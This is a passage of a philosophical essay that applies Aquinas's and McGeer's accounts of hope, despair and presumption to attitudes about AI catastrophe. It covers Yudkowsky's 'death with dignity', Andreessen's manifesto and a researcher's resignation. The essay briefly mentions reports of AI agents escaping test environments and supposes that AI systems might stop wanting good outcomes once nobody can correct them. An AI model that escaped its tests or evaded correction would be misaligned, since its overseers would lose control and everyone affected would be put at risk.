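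*Wilful* hope looks more admirable at first. On McGeer's account, a wilful hoper relies too heavily on their own powers and plans, treats other people as instruments, and has staked their sense of who they are on success. Nicholas Bulstrode, a banker, hopes to serve God through his wealth and influence, and he works hard at it. He is about to marry a rich widow who wants to leave her money to her long-lost daughter. He finds the daughter, tells the widow that he has not, and pays the one man who knows the truth to keep quiet, reasoning that God's cause will make better use of the fortune. Years later the secret comes out, and Bulstrode leaves town in disgrace, convinced that God has singled him out for punishment.

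Fred and Bulstrode are both very hopeful, but they go wrong in opposite directions, Fred by leaning on others and Bulstrode by using them. Grasso (2026), in *Going Further Together*, an article on hope in Christian communities, points out that McGeer's two kinds of hope mirror the two kinds of presumption in Aquinas. Wishful hope resembles the presumption of someone who expects God to save them without making any effort themselves, and wilful hope resembles that of someone who thinks they can reach heaven unaided. For McGeer, despair tends to follow when either kind of hope collapses, because neither person has learned to bear disappointment or to aim at something else.

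McGeer's account of motives is plausible but thinly supported. She speculates that wishful hopers had indulgent parents and that wilful hopers had parents who rewarded success and offered no comfort after failure. Her cases come from a novel, so they can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. Aquinas thinks people who overrate their own power want glory, whereas McGeer thinks they are afraid of not mattering. The same person could have both motives.

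McGeer calls the better alternative *responsive* hope. People who have it recognize their own and others' limits, keep working within them, and support other people's hopes. Her main example is Dorothea Brooke's treatment of Lydgate, a doctor whom the town wrongly suspects of taking a bribe. Dorothea asks to hear his side, offers to help fund his hospital, and tells him that she believes in him, and he begins to recover his confidence. McGeer concedes that such support may not make any specific hope more likely to come true, and claims only that those who receive it are less likely to slide from disappointment into lasting despair. Supporting someone's hope can also mean challenging it, by asking them to be more exact about what they want and how they expect to get it.

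Other writers classify these faults differently. *Epilogue* (2011), the last chapter of the book *Hope*, applies Aristotle's framework to two virtues, hope and hopefulness, and names six forms of excess and deficiency. Presumption is too much hope, while despair and resignation are too little. Naivety and fantasy are too much hopefulness, and cynicism is too little. It describes a presumptuous person as someone who hopes for something out of reach, leaves other people to supply it and does nothing towards it. These faults go together in Fred, but they can occur separately. Bulstrode acts constantly, and a person may hope for something possible and still leave all the work to others.

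Too little hope is no more clearly defined than too much. In *Guises of Despair*, Han-Pile (2025) says that she and Stern did not look closely at despair in their earlier defence of hope. They left open whether it consists in losing one's hopes, losing the ground of hope or being hopeless.

### Five places where hope can go wrong

These disagreements are easier to follow if "too much hope" and "too little hope" are taken to cover several faults. A person can misjudge the worth or probability of what they hope for, attend to the wrong things, do too much or too little, or rely on others badly. None of these writers gives the list in this form, but at least one of them describes each fault.

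A person can misjudge the **worth of the end** by wanting something bad, like the officer planning a coup, or by wanting a good thing so much that any means seem justified. McGeer warns that people who fixate on a hoped-for end may stop thinking sensibly or morally about how they pursue it. With AI, this might be someone so taken with the cures and wealth it could bring that they hardly consider the danger to everyone else. A person can also lose the sense that a good is worth any trouble. Grasso describes this as one of Aquinas's two routes to despair, by way of *acedia*, or sloth in the older sense. The person stops trying because they no longer care enough about the good, not because they have concluded that it is out of reach.

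**Credence** should fit the facts. Aquinas says that the mind reaches its mean when it judges things to be as they are. It exceeds the mean by affirming something false and falls short by denying something true. Strong desire can distort this judgment, and he notes that we tend to think we can easily get what we greatly desire through other people. But a wrong estimate is not automatically a vice, especially on AI catastrophe, about which careful people will honestly disagree.

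**Attention** can go wrong even when the estimate is right, as with the two prisoners who had the same odds of escape. A person who puts the danger at 10% may never think about it, or may think about nothing else. The right focus also depends on the task. An engineer deciding whether to start on a new safety method needs to see how it could work. Once she is testing it, she ought to dwell on how it could fail, and a colleague who tells her to be more hopeful at that point is giving her bad advice.

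Aquinas's questions about time, place and purpose help most in judging **effort**. Fred does too little. Someone does too much, in Aquinas's sense, if they strive for a thing as though it were within their power when it isn't. The right amount depends on what a person can contribute and on their other duties. A nurse with two small children who votes with AI policy in mind and does nothing else about it may be doing the right amount.

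**Reliance on others** distinguishes Fred from Bulstrode. It is separate from effort, because a person who trusts nobody may work seventy hours a week on AI safety or not at all. Someone may also rely on the right people for the wrong thing, for instance by expecting a safety researcher to stop a product launch that only the company's board can stop.

A person can be right about some of these and wrong about others. A researcher who wants a good end, has a defensible estimate and works hard may still ruin a project by refusing all help. Telling her that she hopes too much or too little would not help her find the mistake.

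### Ten per cent and ninety per cent

Suppose Nadia puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and Tom puts it at 90%. Each could join a project that they believe would cut the chance by one percentage point. It doesn't follow from their estimates that Nadia can relax because things will probably be fine, or that Tom should give up because the situation is hopeless.

Let *V* be the value of a future without the catastrophe, and count the catastrophe itself as zero. A person whose credence in catastrophe is *p* then expects (1 − *p*)*V*. If the project cuts the risk by one percentage point, they expect (1 − *p* + 0.01)*V*, a gain of 0.01*V* whatever *p* is. Nadia goes from 0.90*V* to 0.91*V*, and Tom goes from 0.10*V* to 0.11*V*. On either estimate, the project prevents the catastrophe in one of a hundred equally likely futures. If Nadia and Tom value the future equally and would give up the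 same amount to do the work, they have the same reason to do it.

To conclude that the situation is hopeless, Tom has to add a claim to his 90% estimate of catastrophe, such as that no project open to him would lower the risk at all. Nadia also has to add a claim to conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe is fine, perhaps that somebody else will remove the remaining danger in time. Few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. These added claims may be true, but Tom and Nadia need separate evidence for them.

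Tom can also be pessimistic and still hope. *Despair and Hopelessness* distinguishes hoping for an outcome from being hopeful that it will happen. It uses "despair" for the loss of hopefulness, which is much milder than Aquinas's turning away, so Tom might despair in this sense and still go to work.

The example assumes that the project cuts the risk by one point for both of them. In practice, how much a project helps may depend on how high the risk already is. The table compares three ways the same work might affect the risk.

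| What the work does | Nadia's risk | Tom's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by one percentage point | 10% to 9% | 90% to 89% |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 10% to 9% | 90% to 81% |
| Raises the chance of a good outcome by a tenth | 10% to 1% | 90% to 89% |

The second row would fit work that closes off one of several routes to disaster, and it gives Tom nine times as much reason to take part as Nadia. The third would fit work that makes one condition of success more likely when several must all be met, and it gives Nadia nine times as much reason as Tom. So Tom may have a reasonable argument for staying out if he thinks that safety requires many unlikely things to go right and that he could help with only one of them. But that argument is about how the work affects the outcome, and someone could show him that he is mistaken about this without disputing his 90%.

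Very extreme credences limit how much risk a person can expect to remove. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has no full percentage point to cut, and removing the whole danger would be worth only a hundredth of what the project is worth to Nadia. Someone who puts it at 99.9% could in theory cut a point, but that would multiply the chance of a good outcome by eleven, which is a lot to expect of one project.

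Whether Nadia and Tom hope well also depends on things the arithmetic doesn't include. Nadia may stay out because she is caring for a sick parent. Tom may join because he can't bear the thought of anyone else saving the world, and treat his colleagues as rivals. Each of the four combinations of credence and choice includes people who hope well and people who hope badly.

### Does praise of a mean favour moderate estimates?

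A critic may suspect that anyone who praises hope as a mean between despair and presumption has already sided with people whose estimates of AI risk are moderate. The suspicion has some basis, because readers may well place the pessimists at one end and the optimists at the other, and conclude that a sensible estimate is something like 30%.

Aquinas gives no ground for assuming that the truth lies midway between two opinions, because he holds that the mind's mean is agreement with the facts. He considers the example of faith in Christ, which Boethius had described as a middle way between two heresies. Nestorius taught that Christ has two persons and two natures, Eutyches taught one person and one nature, and the Church teaches one person and two natures. The orthodox view agrees with each heretic on one point, but nobody could have found it by taking the midpoint between them.

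A midpoint also depends on whose opinions one starts with. The two most extreme estimates mentioned earlier, 0.01% and 99.9%, have a midpoint of about 50%. If the highest estimate were 10% instead, the midpoint would fall to about 5%. It would do so without any change in AI, which makes it a poor guide to the actual risk.

The critic has a better point about the assumptions built into the vices. Calling someone presumptuous means saying that they ignore what a good outcome requires, which assumes that it requires something difficult. An engineer who has studied the problem and thinks AI systems will be easy to control disputes that assumption. Calling someone despairing assumes that a good outcome is still possible, and a fatalist, who thinks the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, disputes that. Aquinas leaves room for both. If the engineer is right, the good is easy to get, and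 she doesn't need hope in his sense. If the fatalist is right that nobody can prevent disaster, he resembles the physician whose patient is beyond help. Calling them presumptuous or despairing doesn't settle whether they are right, so it can't replace an argument with them.

### Is it name-calling?

This leads to the complaint that people who diagnose vices in their opponents are avoiding the opponents' arguments. The worry is fair because the diagnosis is easy to make. A person who says that humanity is doomed can be dismissed as despairing, and one who says that AI will be safe as presumptuous. Any further evidence they offer then looks like another symptom of the vice.

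The Conversation's essay on American democracy defines the two vices well. A presumptuous citizen denies that the goal is difficult and that they have any responsibility for reaching it, while a despairing citizen denies that it is possible. As evidence of presumption, the essay cites a political scientist's observation that voters have not changed their behaviour despite a widespread feeling of crisis. But a citizen who already votes for the candidates they think will protect democracy has no reason to change. Their steady voting could come from presumption or from having taken the danger seriously for years.

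Aquinas faults both vices for following a false judgment, which gives some protection against this. Whoever makes the charge has to show first that the judgment is false, or at least badly supported, and the opponent can answer at that stage. Even someone in despair may have the odds right. It would be circular to argue that they despair because they wrongly think the cause is lost, and that they are wrong to think so because they despair.

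A vice is also a stable disposition, so it is hard to detect from outside. One bleak essay or cheerful interview shows very little about how a person responds when the evidence changes. Friends and colleagues see more, and they can ask the questions McGeer recommends: what exactly are you hoping for, what has to happen first, and who is going to do it? The person answering may have better reasons than anyone expected.

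## Despair about AI

Aquinas defines despair and also explains what leads people to it. His explanation helps distinguish someone who has given up on avoiding an AI catastrophe from someone who only thinks the danger is very high.

### How despair develops

Aquinas thinks people can lose hope of a hard good in two ways. They may no longer see it as much of a good, which he blames chiefly on the love of bodily pleasures, because it spoils the taste for anything else. Or they may come to think that they can't get it, either by themselves or with help. He traces this second judgment to acedia, "a sadness that casts down the spirit". Someone who is deeply downcast feels that they will never be able to rise to anything good. (Grasso links acedia with the loss of interest, but in Aquinas's text it mainly produces the feeling that the good is out of reach.)

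Sadness leads to despair partly by directing attention. Aquinas observes that a person in the grip of an emotion thinks mostly about what suits it, so a sorrowful person dwells on sad things and can think of other things only with great effort. Someone who is frightened of AI might read every report of an AI agent escaping its test environment and skip the reports of safeguards that worked. Everything they read could be accurate and still leave them with a distorted picture. Aquinas adds that despair can grow from something good, as when a person lets a fitting horror at their own sins become an occasion for despair. Alarm about AI can probably lead to despair in the same way, even when the danger fully justifies it.

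Aquinas describes a penitent who believes that the Church can forgive sins but thinks there is no pardon for him. He compares this to an argument with a missing premise, because nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular case from a general statement alone, and nobody can pursue a particular thing without some judgment about it. With AI, the general belief might be that public pressure makes companies more careful. That belief will move a person to write to their representative only if they also think their letter would add to the pressure. A sad or exhausted person may lose the second belief while keeping the first.

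The philosopher Rebecca DeYoung, in *The Roots of Despair*, reconstructs how acedia hardens into despair. She says that Aquinas only sketches this process and that she is filling in the rest. On her reading, acedia is resistance to the demands of a relationship with God, not simply laziness. People with acedia begin by avoiding those demands. They neglect ordinary duties, or shrink from larger ones because they feel sure of failing. They may also distract themselves with work or charity as well as entertainment, so acedia can look like energy. When avoidance stops working, they start to resent whatever reminds them of what they are avoiding. Despair comes last, when they have cut themselves off from the only help that could save them. DeYoung describes this as "choosing against hope".

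One of DeYoung's examples is a child who wants to finish a 1,000-piece puzzle that is too hard for her alone, but refuses her parent's help. She is right that she can't finish it, but that is because she has ruled out help. Similarly, a campaign group could refuse to deal with any government or AI company and then conclude, correctly, that it has no way to make AI safer.

Suppose a safety researcher starts skipping discussions of AI risk because they tire him. He takes on extra, unrelated work and gets irritated with a colleague who keeps sending round draft legislation. Two years later he announces that the cause was always hopeless. If DeYoung is right about how despair forms, he reached that conclusion at the end of the process, and arguing with him about probabilities would probably do little good. She thinks that correcting someone's beliefs does not cure entrenched despair. She suggests,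 among other things, using outside incentives to draw the person back into abandoned practices, though she expects this to work only rarely. For the researcher, this might mean a small job with a deadline and a colleague who needs the result.

DeYoung's account of acedia applies only loosely to AI. She assumes that the person already shares in God's life and is resisting it, and says her analysis does not cover other cases. An exhausted researcher may need a long holiday, or may be suffering from depression, which is an illness and not a vice. People can also have good reasons to leave a field after ten years of hard work. Acedia is a plausible explanation only if the person avoided the subject before finding reasons to give up.

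### Whether despair can be fitting

Aquinas uses "despair" for both a vice, which is always a fault, and an emotion. Three writers in the journal *New Blackfriars* have disagreed about whether the emotion can ever be fitting. Aquinas holds that no emotion is good or bad in itself. Michael Miller, in *Aquinas on the Passion of Despair* (2011), accepts this for hatred, since people can come to hate their own sins, but not for despair. He argues that despair paralyses the soul and can't lead to any good, and that people must always avoid it.

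Froula (2016), in *Aquinas on the Moral Neutrality of the Passion of Despair*, thinks Miller misunderstands what Aquinas means by neutral. Emotions are neutral when we consider them simply as movements that humans share with animals, and they become good or bad only insofar as a person's reason and will can govern them. So Aquinas's claim that despair is neutral would stand even if despair always misled people, which Froula denies. He gives the example of a starving man under a tall apple tree who can't reach the best apple, at the top, without risking a serious fall. The man should despair of that apple and eat the ones lower down. Similarly, a cheetah that kept chasing an antelope it could not catch would die of heat exhaustion. Froula adds that the harshest passages Miller quotes come from Aquinas's discussion of the sin of despair, which is an act of the will and not an emotion.

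Bobier (2019), in *Revisiting Aquinas on the Passion of Despair*, argues that some people with harmful hopes would be better off despairing, such as a stalker who hopes that a celebrity will fall in love with him, or a gambler who spends the family's money on lottery tickets. He also argues that despair need not paralyze people. Aquinas notes that soldiers who despair of escaping can be dangerous in battle. Miller objects that they must be fighting out of some remaining hope, and Bobier agrees, because Aquinas says that they hope to avenge their deaths. But Bobier thinks Miller goes too far in claiming that someone who despairs can't seek any good, since people can despair of one thing and hope for another.

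Miller's critics seem to be right about the emotion. A research group that concludes its safety method will never work on more powerful systems should drop it, and disappointment may help the group do so. But Miller's worry is more convincing when the good is very large. While the starving man can eat other apples, someone who despairs of human survival has little else to turn to, because nearly everything people hope for, from a career to their children's lives, depends on it. Such despair could easily spread to everything else.

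Despair about AI is hard to correct. Bobier cites Aristotle's remark that nobody deliberates about what they think impossible, so a student who is certain of failing a test will not consider how to pass it. If she is wrong, she has stopped looking for evidence of her mistake. A person therefore needs much stronger grounds to give up on surviving AI than on one method or one deadline.

### The idle argument

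People can reach despair through reasoning as well as sadness. They begin by thinking that catastrophe is likely, come to treat it as certain, and conclude that nothing they do matters, so they may as well stop trying.

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar argument, called the idle argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. According to this argument, if you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed in fate himself, replied that the recovery and the doctor's visit may be fated together. You may be fated to recover because you are fated to call the doctor, and in that case you would not have recovered without calling one.

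The argument for despair about AI replaces fate with a high probability of catastrophe. It moves from "likely" to "certain", and then from "certain" to "nothing I do matters". The first step is a mistake, because a 90% chance of catastrophe leaves a 10% chance of avoiding it. Whether the second step works depends on why the person is certain. If they expect catastrophe because they expect everyone, including themselves, to do very little, they are using their own idleness as a reason to be idle. If they think it would come even if they and many others tried their hardest, it does follow that their efforts can't prevent it, but they have assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

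Someone can think that an AI catastrophe is very likely and still consistently think that action would reduce the risk. Suppose they think a campaign for a treaty is equally likely to go ahead or collapse, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 88% if it goes ahead and 92% if it collapses. Their overall estimate is 90%, and the campaign clearly matters. If their overall estimate were 99.9%, the two figures could differ by at most 0.2 percentage points (99.8% and 100%). Only an estimate of exactly 100% would rule out any benefit from the campaign, and nobody has evidence about AI that would justify that certainty.

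Some people who say "nothing I do matters" are making a better argument, that one person's contribution is tiny. But more than eight billion people are alive, so an action that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them on average. A given person may not be able to achieve even that, depending on their skills and the work available, and a clumsy effort could make things worse.

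Even the last step, from "nothing I do matters" to giving up, is doubtful. A person who can't change the outcome has no reason to act for the sake of changing it, but they may still have other reasons to act, such as keeping a promise or wanting to tell the truth about what is happening.

People don't always take these steps in order. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes someone who badly wants humanity to survive but thinks that nothing they do has a decent chance of helping. Such people often do nothing, even though some action would still be best. They may stay in bed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. This is close to the neglect and distraction that DeYoung describes, and someone who has slipped into it has a motive to round a 90% chance of catastrophe up to 100%.

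### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent many years on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. His colleague Nate Soares wrote in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". In a 2022 essay on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable and that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, but a colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and one of the answers at the end were jokes.

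Yudkowsky's position sounds like despair in Aquinas's sense, since he wants humanity to survive and calls its survival unattainable. But he measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so people can gain dignity only by making survival more likely. He calls it ridiculous to think that dignity means accepting certain death and no longer fighting, because giving up would not improve the odds.

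Yudkowsky's scale awards one "bit" of dignity for each doubling of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change adds about 167 times as much chance of survival. Someone comparing two projects from the same starting point will still choose correctly, because the project that earns more dignity also raises the chance of survival more. The scale only makes a small gain feel larger when the situation is very bad, which is presumably why Yudkowsky recommends it to people who find it hard to keep going.

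Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to himself. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and is now trying a little less hard. Reducing his effort could be a sensible response to his estimate, because effort achieves less when the chance is already close to zero, but an observer would find it difficult to distinguish from the early stages of acedia.

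Some of his critics disputed the estimate. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", the S-shaped curve that relates the odds to the chance of success and is steepest in the middle. It argues that the future could go many different ways, so extra effort is especially valuable now, and adds that this is no reason to relax. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants the estimate for the sake of argument but objects to the attitude. It calls the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and prefers "play to your outs", an expression from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing hand. Both phrases lead to much the same work but direct attention to different things, as the two prisoners did with their one-in-three chance of escape. The second post concedes that people's minds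 work differently, and Yudkowsky's readers did vary. One wrote that his essay had brought them to tears, while others seemed to cope perfectly well.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that we are not on course to solve the difficulties of alignment in practice, though he doesn't claim that any of them would be impossible for human science given a hundred years and unlimited attempts. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up session for the podcast Bankless, an interviewer reads him a remark attributed to one of MIRI's directors: "We’ve given up hope, but not the fight." Yudkowsky asks what else there is to do, and says that if you have no good ideas, you pursue your mediocre ones until the world ends.

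In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The title is a conditional, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building such AI. Fatalists would have no reason to write such a book. The same year, MIRI's *The Problem* made the case for free, partly because the book was long and cost money. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said that it planned to try projects unlike any it had attempted before the book.

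These texts combine a near-certain expectation of disaster with effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky seems to have despaired of a technical solution arriving in time, much as Froula's starving man despairs of the highest apple, and he and his colleagues have turned to public argument and policy. His essay does resemble Aquinas's recoil where it advises readers not to invest their emotions in a survival they probably won't get. He may be protecting their ability to work, or he may have stopped letting himself want the good very much. We can't tell which from public writings.

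### Resignations, and resignation

Resigning from a job can look like despair. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, his posts were viewed more than 125 million times. Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested.

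Coxon told interviewers that he at first decided only to leave, because he could no longer be part of the work, and later realised that resigning could itself be useful. At that point he was leaving a company but still pursuing the good. He doubts that the industry is on track to stop racing, yet he asks the companies to coordinate and suggests a temporary ban on improving what models can do. International Business Times quotes his closing question to former colleagues, whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The phrase is a short form of the idle argument, which Coxon rejects.

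Some people who share much of Coxon's alarm have stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's thread, writing in a personal capacity. Whether someone leaves or stays is not evidence of whether they despair or hope. A person may stay because they can do useful work there, or because they think nothing they do makes any difference and the pay is good.

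Resignation among the wider public is harder to identify. An article in Prospect, published soon after Coxon left, mentions "the current AI fatalism" as something its readers will recognise, but doesn't measure it. The article also gives another explanation for why people do little about AI risk, drawn from the philosopher Günther Anders. Writing after Hiroshima, Anders argued that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine, which he called the "Promethean gap". They could know that something might kill millions and still not feel that it was real. A person in this condition has never really taken the danger in, so they haven't turned away from anything.

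Imagine a student who shrugs and says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030, so there is no point in revising for an exam. She may be in despair. She may be joking, or she may have found a grand excuse for not revising. Or she may be repeating a sentence that means very little to her, as Anders would suspect. It would help to know whether she ever worried about AI and what she did when she was worried. It would also matter for what a friend should say next. A vivid description of the danger might reach someone who hasn't taken it in, but it could easily make things worse for someone who thinks of little else. (How people respond to gloomy messages is something that experiments can test.)

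### Effort without hope

If Yudkowsky can keep working after giving up hope, perhaps people don't need hope. Several writers think duty or dignity is a better motive, because a person can act from either without expecting to succeed.

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends something close to this in her book *Hopeful Pessimism*, which The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* discusses. She draws on Albert Camus, the French writer who joined the resistance against the Nazis and distrusted hope in any "great idea", religious or secular, that distracted people from reality. As she reads him, people owe it to one another to do what justice and solidarity require, and should do it without any confidence of victory. She asks people to work for change while expecting nothing from it except the knowledge that they have done what morality asks.

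This view has an advantage over hope. A person who works because success seems possible has less reason to continue each time the news gets worse, but a person who works from duty can carry on regardless. It also guards against passivity. The Irish Times column argues that a vague hope in technology has weakened action on climate change, and a similar hope could easily weaken action on AI. Some duties also don't depend on success. An engineer who thinks that a company is about to release a dangerous system should not lie about its test results, even if she is sure that the release will go ahead.

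But duty can't guide most of the work. Someone who owes it to others to prevent their suffering has to choose how, and she can only do that by asking which methods might succeed. If she thinks that neither a treaty nor a new testing method could make any difference, duty gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, and she might choose whatever looks bravest. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that people are graded on what happens, not on how hard they tried. Yudkowsky partly avoids the problem by tying dignity to the odds of survival, but that makes his version of effort without hope depend on the possibility of success.

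According to the Irish Times, van der Lugt says that because the future is uncertain, things can always change for the better as well as for the worse. By most of the definitions in this debate, someone who believes this, wants the better outcome and acts on that basis is hoping. Van der Lugt has given up the expectation of success, which is closer to optimism. Her disagreement with Aquinas about effort may therefore be small, although he would not accept that the most people can look forward to is knowing they have done their duty.

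Hope is hardest to defend when someone thinks success is impossible and carries on anyway. Aquinas's physician, who rightly despairs of a cure, might still visit the patient every day, relieve the pain and speak honestly to the family. It would be absurd to tell him to be more hopeful. If humanity's situation were like that patient's, people would still have good reason to look after one another and tell the truth, and hope of survival would add nothing.

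Hope does add something when the outcome is still open. Someone who acts only from duty, and is sure of failing, has no reason to look for a better method or to notice when a government changes its mind. She may also find it hard to recruit colleagues, since most people want some reason to think a project could work. Here too, a gloomy forecast differs from a closed mind in whether the person would respond to good news. Van der Lugt's hopeful pessimist would respond, but someone who has accepted defeat might not, however hard she works.

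### Desperation

Despair can also make people reckless. Aquinas warns that when people give up hope they "rush headlong into sin". They no longer have a reason to hold back, because they think they have already lost what they wanted to protect. Someone who believes AI is certain to kill everyone might think any scheme is worth trying, including fraud, sabotage or violence, because it can't make things worse.

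Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning in the essay on dignity. He imagines someone with a clever scheme who dismisses every objection by saying that if the objection is right, we are all dead anyway. He replies that people who argue like this rarely do it only once. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they assume it is false, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Three such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, leave less than a 1% chance that the scheme fits reality. Yudkowsky thinks such schemes usually do harm. They take resources from better work, and if good people lie for the cause, nobody can rely on their word when they need to cooperate.

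The claim that there is nothing to lose is also false unless the chance of survival is exactly zero. Suppose it is 2%, and a reckless plan has a one-in-ten chance of doubling it to 4% and otherwise halves it to 1%. On average the plan lowers the chance to 1.3%. A person who has rounded 2% down to zero will not notice the loss. Rounding down also makes it easy to overlook the harm to other people, who may be robbed or injured now for a rescue that probably won't work.

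One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that people should still break ethical rules if doing so would raise the odds by even a tiny amount. Another replied that people are often wrong about whether breaking the rules would raise or lower the odds. That reply is convincing, particularly for someone acting alone. Desperate people have a strong motive to believe their plan will help, and if they work in secret, nobody can tell them why it won't.

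Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, does not expect a meaningful pause in AI development. She expects that AI able to outperform the top human experts will probably exist within three years, and that it won't be aligned in the way people are seeking. Many people she hears from say that humanity loses at that point and the game is over. Seru thinks this belief leads them to stake everything on forcing AI systems to obey in time, and to treat those systems in ways that could make later cooperation harder. She believes that people and AI systems could still live well together without that kind of control, so she asks others to "play it out", keep their word to the systems and work with them on shared problems.

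Seru has despaired of one good, a pause, and hopes for another that she thinks people have overlooked. Froula recommends this, and she is right that a person who can imagine only one acceptable outcome will be tempted to do anything to get it. The good Seru hopes for may not be available, though. She points out that AI systems already seem to want good outcomes for people in many circumstances, but she doesn't show that they would still want them once nobody could correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superhuman AI would kill everyone. If they are right, the future Seru hopes for is impossible, and keeping promises to AI systems may still be decent but won't save anyone. To hope well for what Seru hopes for, a person would need evidence about how AI systems behave when they have real power over people and could get away with harming them.

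## Presumption about AI

Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of presumption by whether a person relies on their own power or someone else's help, and he gives each a different cause. Both have counterparts among people who are confident that AI will turn out well. These people may have good grounds for their confidence, so confidence alone isn't presumption.

### Relying on oneself and relying on help

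In *Presumption*, Aquinas traces overconfidence in one's own power to vainglory, an excessive love of glory. People who want great glory attempt things that are too hard for them, especially new things, because novelty wins more admiration.

Aquinas traces the hope of pardon without repentance to pride. People who hope this way think so highly of themselves that they don't expect God to punish them or shut them out. Aquinas judges this a graver sin than overrating oneself, which only exaggerates a human power.

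The comparison with AI is an inference. The counterpart of someone who presumes on their own power is a developer who feels sure of controlling whatever they build. Vainglory fits fairly well as a cause here, since the first company to build a new kind of system gets far more attention than one that makes an existing system safer. The counterpart of someone who presumes on God is a person who expects progress, markets or AI itself to remove the danger without anyone doing the necessary work. Pride is a less obvious cause in this case, since many people who assume things will work out have probably never thought themselves special and have just lived through a long run of technologies that did.

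Aquinas returns to self-reliance in *Of Presumption*, where he treats presumption as the vice that exceeds magnanimity. He measures the excess against the person's ability, so a presumptuous person may aim at something smaller than a magnanimous person does. A five-person firm may be presumptuous in promising a hospital a chatbot that never makes mistakes, while a large research programme on controlling superhuman AI may not be. He adds that people can overrate their knowledge or virtue, or think themselves great because of something irrelevant, such as riches. An AI company's valuation is good evidence that it can raise money, but not that it can control what it builds.

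He also argues that it would be presumptuous for someone of imperfect virtue to attempt immediately what only a person of perfect virtue can do, but not to try to improve. Likewise, two developers might describe the same final goal, but one might extend its methods of control a little at a time and check them at each stage, while the other might build a far more capable system before it can reliably control its present one.

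Relying on help is not a fault in itself. Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that what we can do through others we can, in a sense, do ourselves. But the helper has to be able and willing, and it is odd to call a market willing. In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis), R. J. Snell criticises the entrepreneur Brendan McCord for resting a middle way between AI "doom" and "boom" on hope in philosophy. Snell says that to hope, in the older sense, is to trust an agent who wills what you will and cares about what you care about. Anything else is a wish or confidence. On that view, people can't strictly hope in markets or technical progress. They can only be confident that a process which worked before will work again, and they need to know what made it work.

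### Andreessen and the upward spiral

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, comes close to expecting a good future without conditions. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, and gives as examples the invention of the Green Revolution in response to starvation and of vaccines in response to pandemics. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says technology and markets together form a machine that "spirals continuously upward". He also says people will always be the masters of technology.

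The list is good evidence that people often solve problems, but it leaves out what solving them took. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people before anyone had a vaccine, and even then eradicating it took a long international campaign. People could learn from those deaths because most of humanity survived. After extinction nobody would be left to invent a remedy, so a record of problems solved after the damage began is little evidence about that danger.

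His confidence in markets has a similar gap. Andreessen explains that sellers learn or change when buyers stay away. This works for a chatbot that gives bad answers, because the customer notices and is the one harmed. But the risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people who never bought anything, and a customer who wants a useful system has little reason to pay extra to reduce it. Markets might reward safety if the law made dangerous systems expensive to sell, but someone would have to pass and enforce that law.

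Andreessen could reply that methods for controlling AI are technology too, so on his own principle more technology should solve the problem, and that would be a respectable hope. But his list of names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation begins with "existential risk" and later includes "trust and safety" and "risk management". Expecting technology to solve its own problems while treating much of the effort to find and fix them as an enemy is very like expecting pardon without repentance.

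Andreessen does have a serious argument against caution. He says that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls this a form of murder. The harm from delay is real, but whether it justifies going ahead depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a year's delay led to ten million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Andreessen gives no estimate of the risk, so he can't show that the delay would do more harm than good.

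Calling the whole manifesto presumptuous would be unfair, though. He says that he is no utopian, that change happens at the margin, and that people should test ideas empirically. He ends with a passage from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for what it holds. Someone who took that seriously would want to know which AI systems are dangerous and what could be done about them. The manifesto's confidence in an upward spiral is hard to reconcile with this ending, and a reader could come away with either view.

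### Optimism with conditions

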